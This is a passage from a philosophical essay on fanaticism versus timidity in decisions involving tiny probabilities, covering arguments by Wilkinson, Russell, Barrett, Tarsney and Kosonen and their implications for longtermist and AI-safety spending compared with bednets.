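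One can avoid this by accepting Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome never changes a ranking. Tail discounting satisfies it. But Wilkinson shows that *uncertainty* about Egypt can still change the ranking.

The argument uses stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level, and a prospect is better than any it dominates. Suppose that, on some theory, no payoff V is large enough to make a 1-in-1,000 chance of V better than a sure gain of 1. Neither option dominates the other, since the sure gain is more likely to yield at least 1 and the gamble is more likely to yield at least V.

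We now add to both options an uncertain amount B, the value of everything that happened in ancient Egypt. B is independent of whether the long shot pays off, and has a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with a scale of 1,000. This bell-shaped curve has very heavy tails, and half of its probability lies between −1,000 and 1,000. If V is a million, the chances of reaching various totals are as follows.

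| Total value of at least | Sure gain plus B | Long shot plus B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10,000 | 0.968278 | 0.968306 |
| −1,000 | 0.750159 | 0.750250 |
| 0 | 0.500318 | 0.500500 |
| 1,000 | 0.250159 | 0.250750 |
| 10,000 | 0.031729 | 0.032693 |

The long shot is more likely than the sure gain to reach any given total, not only those shown. The sure gain makes the difference only if B falls short of the total by 1 or less, and B is so spread out that the probability of this is at most about 0.0003. The long shot makes the difference if it pays off and B falls short by up to a million. For a total of zero, the probability of this is about 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.0005. For very low totals, B is unlikely to fall short at all, but a Cauchy distribution has a heavy tail, so a shortfall of 1 or less is rarer still by comparison. If B had a normal distribution, with its thin tail, such a small shortfall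 would not be rare enough, and the argument would fail.

Two sentences in Wilkinson's explanation of his graphs swap the options and call the safe one dominant. The risky one is dominant, as the argument requires. A similar background exists for any sure gain v and any probability ε, since a Cauchy distribution with a scale of at least v/ε is spread out enough if V is large.

So the theory must rank the long shot higher when people are uncertain about Egypt in this way, but not when they know what happened there. Wilkinson considers this absurd, though less absurd than a ranking that depends on what actually happened.

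### The Indology objection

His last argument replaces Egypt with the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know less. Suppose B is the value of what happened there, and years of research could reveal it exactly. Stochastic dominance implies that the long shot is better than the sure gain now, but Background Independence implies that it would be no better once the research was complete, whatever the result.

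The opponent of fanaticism already knows what they will conclude after doing the research, but they must still prefer the long shot until they have done it. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism itself.

This objection is aimed at views like tail discounting. People who cap utility usually reject Background Independence, so the value of B can affect their final ranking, which gives them a reason to research it. The problem for their view is that the past matters at all.

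### Russell's reply

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021) showed that the general principles behind both arguments also create problems for fanatics. He begins with separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected goods to two prospects does not change which is better. Separability makes the distant-galaxies argument persuasive. But it contradicts stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters and that number has no limit.

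Let W be a St Petersburg gamble that creates 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives, depending on when a fair coin first lands heads. X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each case (1, 3, 7 and so on). W stochastically dominates both, so by separability, W here and another copy of W in a distant galaxy are better than X here and Y there.

Russell then adds a bonus coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap these outcomes. Their individual probabilities stay as described.

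| Bonus coin, and flip on which the other coin first lands heads | W | X | Y | X + Y | W + W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads, 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Heads, 3 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Tails, 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails, 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails, 3 | 8 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

X and Y together always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W. So W + W is both better than X + Y and equally good, which is impossible. Russell adapts the proof from a 2009 result by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane. The proof doesn't assume timidity, so fanatics who accept stochastic dominance must reject unrestricted separability too.

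One way to keep both principles is to deny that only the total number of lives matters. For example, nearby value and distant value could each have their own cap, and an outcome's utility could be the sum of the two. This theory is timid, but it avoids the distant-galaxies argument because distant lives never change the ranking of local options. However, it makes the location of lives matter. Once a galaxy is close to its cap, no number of extra lives there can make up for a serious loss elsewhere.

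Fanatics can instead restrict separability to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. This restricted principle is consistent with stochastic dominance and is enough to revive the distant-galaxies argument. Suppose one option saves one life for sure, and the other, the long shot, has a 1-in-5 chance of saving 1,000. A distant galaxy contains no lives if the long shot would pay off, and otherwise contains 1, 2, 3 or 4, with equal probability. The long shot then has five equally likely totals of 1,000, 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the sure option has 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The long shot dominates, so by restricted separability it is also better without the distant lives. The same construction works for any probability, given enough possible outcomes.

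Russell doubts that anything supports the restricted principle except the idea that unaffected lives are irrelevant, which also supports the unrestricted one. This worry is fair but not decisive, because many rules are sound for finite sums even though they fail for infinite ones. Beckstead and Thomas also say that modest violations of separability might be acceptable, and that they object to the dramatic ones that timidity requires.

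### Knowing what you would conclude

The Indology objection depends on what Russell calls Negative Reflection, the principle that if no possible answer to some question would make one option better than another, the first is not better now. Fanatics also violate this principle.

Suppose two independent generalized St Petersburg gambles differ only in that each prize in the second is slightly larger than the corresponding prize in the first. Fanatics rank both gambles above any prize either can pay. The second gamble is better by stochastic dominance. But its owner knows in advance that, whatever prize it pays, the first gamble, still unplayed, will be better than that prize. Negative Reflection and stochastic dominance together therefore imply that fanaticism is false, so the Indology argument cannot use both to establish it.

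A weaker principle, the Sure Thing Principle, avoids the contradiction. It says that if two options are equally good when some event does not happen, their overall ranking should match their ranking when the event does happen. Applying it repeatedly covers any finite number of possible answers, but not infinitely many. Russell proves that this principle implies fanaticism about goods or about harms when combined with Background Independence, stochastic dominance and some assumptions about comparing and compensating for outcomes.

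An example shows why harms matter to the argument. Suppose n happy lives have utility −2⁻ⁿ, which rises towards a cap of zero as n grows. Adding a fixed number of lives to every outcome multiplies all the utilities by the same positive factor, so rankings never change and Background Independence holds. But if negative values of n represent unhappy lives, ten of them have a utility of −1,024 and twenty about −1 million. Because utility has no lower limit, a tiny chance of enough unhappy lives is worse than a moderate number for certain.

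People who cap utility in both directions can keep the full reflection principles, but they must give up either Background Independence or the idea that gains in one place can always compensate for losses in another. Fanatics can keep the Sure Thing Principle, but they must explain why similar reasoning fails when a question has infinitely many possible answers. Russell does not endorse either side.

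### Barrett's moderation

Barrett thinks such results leave no good reason to accept fanaticism (*In Defence of Moderation*, 2024). Barrett argues that restricting separability to finitely many outcomes makes it useless in practice, because nobody can be certain that distant regions have only finitely many possible states. In 2024, Wilkinson proposed restricting it instead to backgrounds that are statistically independent of the options. Barrett replies that perfect independence is also rare, because facts about physics or human nature might affect both distant lives and the results of our choices.

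Barrett prefers ignoring small probabilities to capping utility, and would make the threshold for ignoring them vague. There would then be no exact swap at which the devil's offers stop being worthwhile, just as there is no exact grain whose removal stops a pile of sand from being a heap.

Ordinary tail discounting can also make a choice depend on lives that the choice cannot affect. Suppose a charity will certainly save 1,000 lives, while a research project has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ lives. With a threshold above 10⁻¹⁸, tail discounting favours the charity. But if there is already a 1 percent chance that 10²⁷ lives will exist anyway, that outcome is no longer confined to the tail, and tail discounting favours the research. Barrett prefers to discount small probabilities of *making* a huge difference to what would have happened anyway. This favours the charity in both cases, and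 lives that the choice cannot affect never matter.

This view sometimes violates stochastic dominance. In the Egypt example, it can favour the sure gain even though the long shot has a better chance of reaching every total. It can also lead people to lose money by trading in a circle. Suppose someone ignores changes in probability of 5 percentage points or less. They start with a sure $1 million and will pay a little to exchange it for a 95 percent chance of $1 million plus a sure $50. They will then pay a little to exchange that for a 90 percent chance of $1 million plus a sure $100. But the original sure million now improves their chance by 10 percentage points, which is too much to ignore, so they will pay to get it back.

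Barrett responds that fanatics can lose more. A fanatic who owns a St Petersburg gamble will pay a little to exchange it for a slightly better one and then, after seeing what the new gamble pays out, will pay any finite amount to get the original back. This is a good reply to someone who defends fanaticism by pointing to costly trades. But fanatics can satisfy stochastic dominance, which is incompatible with Barrett's preferred view.

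### Tarsney's middle way

It is also unclear why the difference one makes should matter in itself. As Tarsney had argued in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), people should ultimately care how well things turn out. A vote, for example, slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning, which may already be close to one half. Anyone who objects to giving up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one should also object to giving it up for a tiny increase in an already substantial chance.

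Tarsney shows that a general rule against these trades leads to a cycle. Under the rule, there is an improvement and a small probability such that making the improvement for sure is always better than shifting that much probability, or less, from a worse outcome to a better one. For example, the improvement could be one happy year and the "small" probability one third.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
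| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P₀ | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| P₁ | 1 year | 5 years | 5 years |
| P₂ | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| P₃ | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |

The states are equally likely. At each step, every state gains one year, but one state also loses four. The rule ranks each option above the one before it, yet P₃ gives three years for sure and P₀ gives four for sure. If the small probability is one in a billion, the table needs a billion states, but the result is the same. Besides the rule, the proof assumes only that preferences contain no cycles, that a better sure outcome is preferable to a worse one, and that any outcome can be improved.

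Caps and tail discounting avoid such cycles, so they must sometimes favour a tiny shift in probability over a sure improvement. Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should adopt a permissive view, on which rationality requires neither accepting long shots nor refusing them. A person may have no preference between P₀ and P₁, choose P₁, and treat that choice as settling the matter. They may then choose P₂ over P₁, but they must refuse P₃, because their earlier choices commit them to ranking P₂ at least as high as P₀, which is better than P₃. The drawbacks are that the view often gives no guidance and that a person's later preferences can depend on which offers came first.

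Someone who leaves long shots unranked in this way is still timid, so the Egyptology objection applies. With enough uncertainty about the past, stochastic dominance changes the long shot from merely permissible to better.

The Indology objection is weaker here, because incomparable options lead to violations of Negative Reflection even when no long shots are involved. In Russell's example, neither a wilderness hike nor a moving one-person show is better than the other, and adding a free sticker to either doesn't make it better than the other. One prospect gives the hike and a sticker on heads and the show on tails. The other gives the show on heads and the hike on tails. The first prospect is better overall, since it offers the same chances of the same activities plus a chance of a sticker, but it is not better given either heads or tails.

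## What timidity implies for longtermist and AI-risk spending

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. The usual argument for it rests on how many people might one day live. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could contain 10²³ humans. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate, as Russell reports it, cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one part in 10²⁴ would be better than saving 100,000 lives today. (An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or anything else that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential.)

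These two figures are inconsistent, because 10²³ lives multiplied by 10⁻²⁴ is a tenth of a life. With 10²³ future lives, the cut in risk must exceed 10⁻¹⁸ to outweigh 100,000 lives. A cut of 10⁻²⁴ is enough only if the future holds more than 10²⁹ lives, which it might if 10²³ is the number of people alive at one time. Either way, the effort would almost certainly achieve nothing. Kosonen suggests, citing the longtermists Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, that ignoring such small probabilities may be one of the most plausible ways to resist the argument.

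However, the tiny number in the argument is the *change* in the probability of a catastrophe, not the probability itself. The longtermist Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. A donor can change that chance only minutely, but a long and good future may be quite likely whatever the donor does. The devil's last ticket, by contrast, offers almost no chance of a long life. Some timid theories treat the two cases very differently.

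### What a cap does to the argument

Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for sure or add d to the probability of a future with 10²³ lives, which is already 50 percent. If value has no cap, the two options are equally good when d is 10⁻²⁰.

Now suppose that N lives have the value N/(N + 10¹¹) and that 10¹¹ people have lived so far. The world's value is then 0.5 without the long future and almost 1 with it, so raising the chance of that future by d adds d/2. Saving 1,000 lives adds about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ if the long future never comes and almost nothing if it does, for an average of 1.25 × 10⁻⁹. The break-even d is therefore 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, or 1 in 400 million, which is more than a hundred billion times what it was without the cap.

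Finally, if there are also 10²³ lives in galaxies that nobody here can ever reach, the world is within 10⁻¹² of the cap whatever happens. The long future would halve the remaining gap, adding 5 × 10⁻¹³, but saving 1,000 lives adds only about 6 × 10⁻³³ on average. The break-even d falls back to about 10⁻²⁰.

Kosonen, drawing largely on a 2021 paper by Greaves and MacAskill, estimates that spending $10,000 on AI safety cuts the risk of extinction or something as bad by 1 in 10 billion. The estimated reduction is 1 in 50 trillion for pandemic prevention and 1 in 33,000 trillion for asteroid detection. The same sum spent on malaria bednets saves about 2.5 lives, so saving 1,000 lives costs about $4 million. The table is based on the assumptions that returns stay constant up to $4 million and that avoiding extinction secures the long future.

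| Use of $4 million | d | No cap | Cap, past lives only | Cap, plus lives in distant galaxies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | Better than 1,000 lives | Better | Better |
| Pandemic prevention | 8 × 10⁻¹² | Better | Worse | Better |
| Asteroid detection | 10⁻¹⁴ | Better | Worse | Better |

So a cap can defeat the longtermist argument, permit it or barely alter it, depending on facts that no donor can influence. The distant-galaxies problem therefore also affects decisions about spending.

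### Uncertainty about everything else

The calculation above treats the number of other lives as known. In reality nobody knows it, and this uncertainty brings the verdicts of many timid theories closer to those of expected value. The Egyptology argument relied on one example of this effect. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) proves more generally that an option with a higher expected value than another also stochastically dominates it when uncertainty about background value is large enough and has heavy enough tails. But the paper also proves that, for any fixed amount of background uncertainty, a long shot with a low enough probability cannot dominate a sure benefit, however large the prize.

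Suppose someone is 95 percent confident that the value of everything they can't affect lies within a range of 1,000 lives. They can take a gamble with a 50 percent chance of causing one death and a chance p of saving two people. The gamble has positive expected value if p is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.2523. If the gamble could save 2,000 people instead of two, it would have positive expected value if p is above 0.00025, but it would dominate doing nothing only if p is above about 0.003, which is twelve times as high.

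Suppose someone who respects stochastic dominance must choose between saving one life for sure and a small chance of saving an astronomical number of lives. They must take the long shot if its probability is above a certain cutoff, but may refuse it if the probability is lower. The cutoff is roughly one divided by the spread of the background uncertainty, measured in lives. Tarsney considers a spread of a billion lives conservative, which puts the cutoff at about 10⁻⁹ or lower. Raising the prize from 10⁵² lives to infinity would hardly change this.

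Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, lowers the cutoff by including animals. Estimates of how many vertebrates have ever lived span several orders of magnitude, and it is unclear whether their lives have been good or bad on average. Tarsney then asks how much $3,500, about enough to save one life, could improve humanity's chance of survival. On one cautious estimate, the risk of extinction this century is 1 percent, biotechnology accounts for a tenth of that risk, and $250 billion would remove a hundredth of the biotechnology risk. $3,500 would then cut the total risk by about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. A more optimistic estimate, that $100 billion would lower total risk by one percentage point, gives 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing both by 100, because survival might not lead to a great future, gives 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 3.5 × 10⁻¹².

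Tarsney's cutoff lies between these two numbers. He thinks a careful analysis would probably favour reducing the risk, but admits there is room for disagreement. He is more confident that some demands fall below the cutoff. For example, at any moment you might be carrying, without symptoms, a new pathogen that could end humanity. Maximising expected value might therefore require you to wear full protective equipment to work every day, but stochastic dominance does not.

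This argument assumes that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total value, with every life counting equally wherever it is. It also assumes that the background is independent of the choice and has heavy tails. Tarsney defends heavy tails by pointing out that if the tails were thin, a person would have to consider one enormous total far more probable than a total one unit larger, with no evidence to separate them. The independence assumption is more doubtful, for the reason Barrett gave against Wilkinson.

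Capping the value of the total doesn't free someone to buy bednets instead of funding longtermist work, because they still prefer larger totals and so must respect stochastic dominance. The same goes for tail discounting. But people who follow Barrett in rejecting stochastic dominance are free to buy bednets, as are those who give extra weight to people alive now.

### Discounting and the far future

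Kosonen examines whether ignoring small probabilities would undermine longtermism. Under tail discounting, it mostly would not. The future could well be better than extinction, and it could also be worse, for example if it contained more suffering than happiness. As long as both possibilities have a probability above the threshold, extinction lies between the tails, and a small shift in its probability counts in full even if extinction is very unlikely.

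Tail discounting may still exclude the most valuable futures, such as those with space settlement or digital minds. Kosonen therefore calculates how long humanity would have to last on Earth for each project to beat bednets, assuming a population of 11 billion and 80-year lives.

| Project | Expected future lives needed | Expected survival needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety | 25 billion | 265 years |
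| Pandemic prevention | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

For humanity to have an expected survival of at least 265 years, the yearly risk of extinction must be no more than 0.38 percent. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century is about 0.18 percent a year, and it includes catastrophes other than extinction. AI safety therefore meets its threshold easily, whereas asteroid detection meets its own only if humanity lasts for most of the time that Earth remains habitable.

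The answer changes if people discount small probabilities of *making a difference*, as Barrett prefers. Kosonen calls one version of this state discounting. It divides the possibilities into three: a catastrophe happens whatever the donor does, no catastrophe happens whatever the donor does, or the donation determines whether one happens. A $10,000 donation to AI safety has a 1 in 10 billion chance of making that difference. Someone who ignores that chance will buy bednets instead, even if the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent.

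Which donations count then depends on the threshold. Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion would exclude the asteroid donation but not a $10,000 donation to AI safety or pandemic prevention. Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would exclude all three.

Kosonen argues more generally that discounting tiny probabilities does not undermine longtermism. Suppose an asteroid is almost certain to hit Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. But operators who discount tiny chances of making a difference will each decline to fire, to avoid a small cost, and the asteroid will almost certainly hit. Discounters could avoid this by considering what everyone can achieve together, but they would then have to do the same for AI safety, where $1 billion might cut the risk by 1 in 100,000. If they instead consider only their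 own chances, Kosonen thinks discounting still fails to undermine longtermism, because it would have them let the asteroid hit.

This seems a little hasty. A chance of 1 in 100,000 is still below Buffon's threshold and only just above Condorcet's, so a strict discounter could take the collective view and still ignore AI safety until spending reached about $10 billion. The collective view also has a familiar problem, since it makes the right choice depend on whether strangers far away face the same choice.

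### Doubts about timidity itself

So far we have assumed that the donor is sure which theory is right, but hardly anyone is. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a person who handles moral uncertainty with expected utility theory will have reckless preferences if they give any credence to a reckless theory.

Under their assumptions, overall utility is a weighted sum of the utilities that the different theories assign. Suppose someone has 99.9 percent credence in a theory that gives x lives a utility of x/(x + 100), and 0.1 percent in one that gives them x/100. The first term of the sum can never exceed 0.999. The second is only x/100,000, but it has no upper limit, so the sum has none either. This person will therefore choose a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁵ lives over saving one life for sure. Someone fully convinced of the uncapped theory would accept the same odds for a little over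 10¹² lives. Near-certainty in timidity therefore raises the number of lives needed to justify the reckless choice about a thousandfold, but does not rule that choice out.

My Favourite Theory, the view that people should act on the moral theory they find most credible, blocks the argument, but it makes the stakes irrelevant. It also depends on how one counts theories. Someone with 40 percent credence in timidity and 20 percent in each of three slightly different reckless theories would act timidly, though they think timidity is probably false. A more radical response is to deny that there is any norm for acting under moral uncertainty. On this view, people should follow the true theory, and if that theory is timid, their doubts about it don't matter.

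*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) surveys ways to keep the expected-utility approach without the fanaticism. Capping the value that each moral theory can assign fails because some credible theories, such as total utilitarianism, have no cap. Nobody can be certain that every rational utility function has a cap, so arguing from that premise that every credible moral theory has one leaves enough doubt to bring the fanaticism back. Another proposal is to rescale the theories statistically so that none can swamp the others. Baker objects that this makes decisions insensitive to the stakes, and takes the problem of fanaticism as a reason to prefer rival approaches to moral uncertainty.

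That seems to be the right lesson for a timid person. If an argument implies that the slightest doubt about a view is enough to defeat it completely, questioning the method of combining theories is at least as natural as giving up the view.

### AI risk

Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the next hundred years at 0.1 percent or more. They think $1 billion of spending on AI safety would remove at least a hundredth of that risk. At that rate, $10,000 would remove one ten-millionth of the risk, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by the 1 in 10 billion used above.

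The first judgment was meant to be very conservative. In a survey published in 2018, the median AI expert gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run outcome of advanced AI would be extremely bad, and Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at 1 in 10.

The second judgment is much harder to check, since nobody can observe how much risk a billion dollars removes. This leaves it open to an objection from the philosopher David Thorstad. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, he criticizes what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit, in which someone answers a challenge to a surprising claim by giving the claim some modest probability, without substantial new evidence, and then relies on the enormous stakes to justify acting on it.

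Thorstad's main example concerns the "time of perils", the hypothesis that existential risk is unusually high now but will later fall to a very low level. If risk stays high instead, the future is less valuable, because humanity probably won't last long even if it survives this century. Suppose each century has the same risk r of ending everything and is worth v if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, and survival is worth v/r, so the gain is f × v. Removing all of this century's risk therefore adds only v, the value of one century.

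This is a serious objection to Bostrom's astronomical figures, but it does less damage to the case for AI safety. With 11 billion people living 80 years each, a century contains about 14 billion lives. If $10,000 removes one ten-millionth of this century's total risk, it is worth about 1,400 lives, compared with 2.5 from bednets. (It would be worth less if AI accounts for only part of the total.)

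The case for AI safety spending can be made even without counting future people. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and $10,000 removes one ten-millionth of the risk, donating that $10,000 to AI safety saves more lives in expectation than donating it to bednets as long as the risk is above about 0.3 percent. At a 5 percent risk, the donation saves 40 lives in expectation, and it would still save more than bednets if the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity.

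None of this requires rejecting timidity in general. The stakes are billions of lives rather than 10²³, so a cap like the one above hardly affects the comparison, and tail discounting still gives weight to small changes in a risk that is itself several percent. The main exception is the view that we should ignore small chances of making a difference. Someone who holds it would dismiss the $10,000 donation, though perhaps not a government programme big enough to cut the risk from 5 percent to 4.

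If $10,000 removes only one ten-billionth of the risk, the donation is worth about 1.4 lives on Thorstad's model, so bednets win. A longtermist can reply that the time of perils hypothesis might be true. Richard Chappell argues that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, and Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give the hypothesis less than about 0.1 percent. With a 0.1 percent chance of 10¹⁷ future lives and an AI risk of 0.1 percent, the donation is worth about 10 lives and beats bednets again, but nearly all of that value comes from an unlikely and enormous future. With the cap from the earlier illustration, and no lives in distant galaxies, bednets win by a factor of about 100,000.
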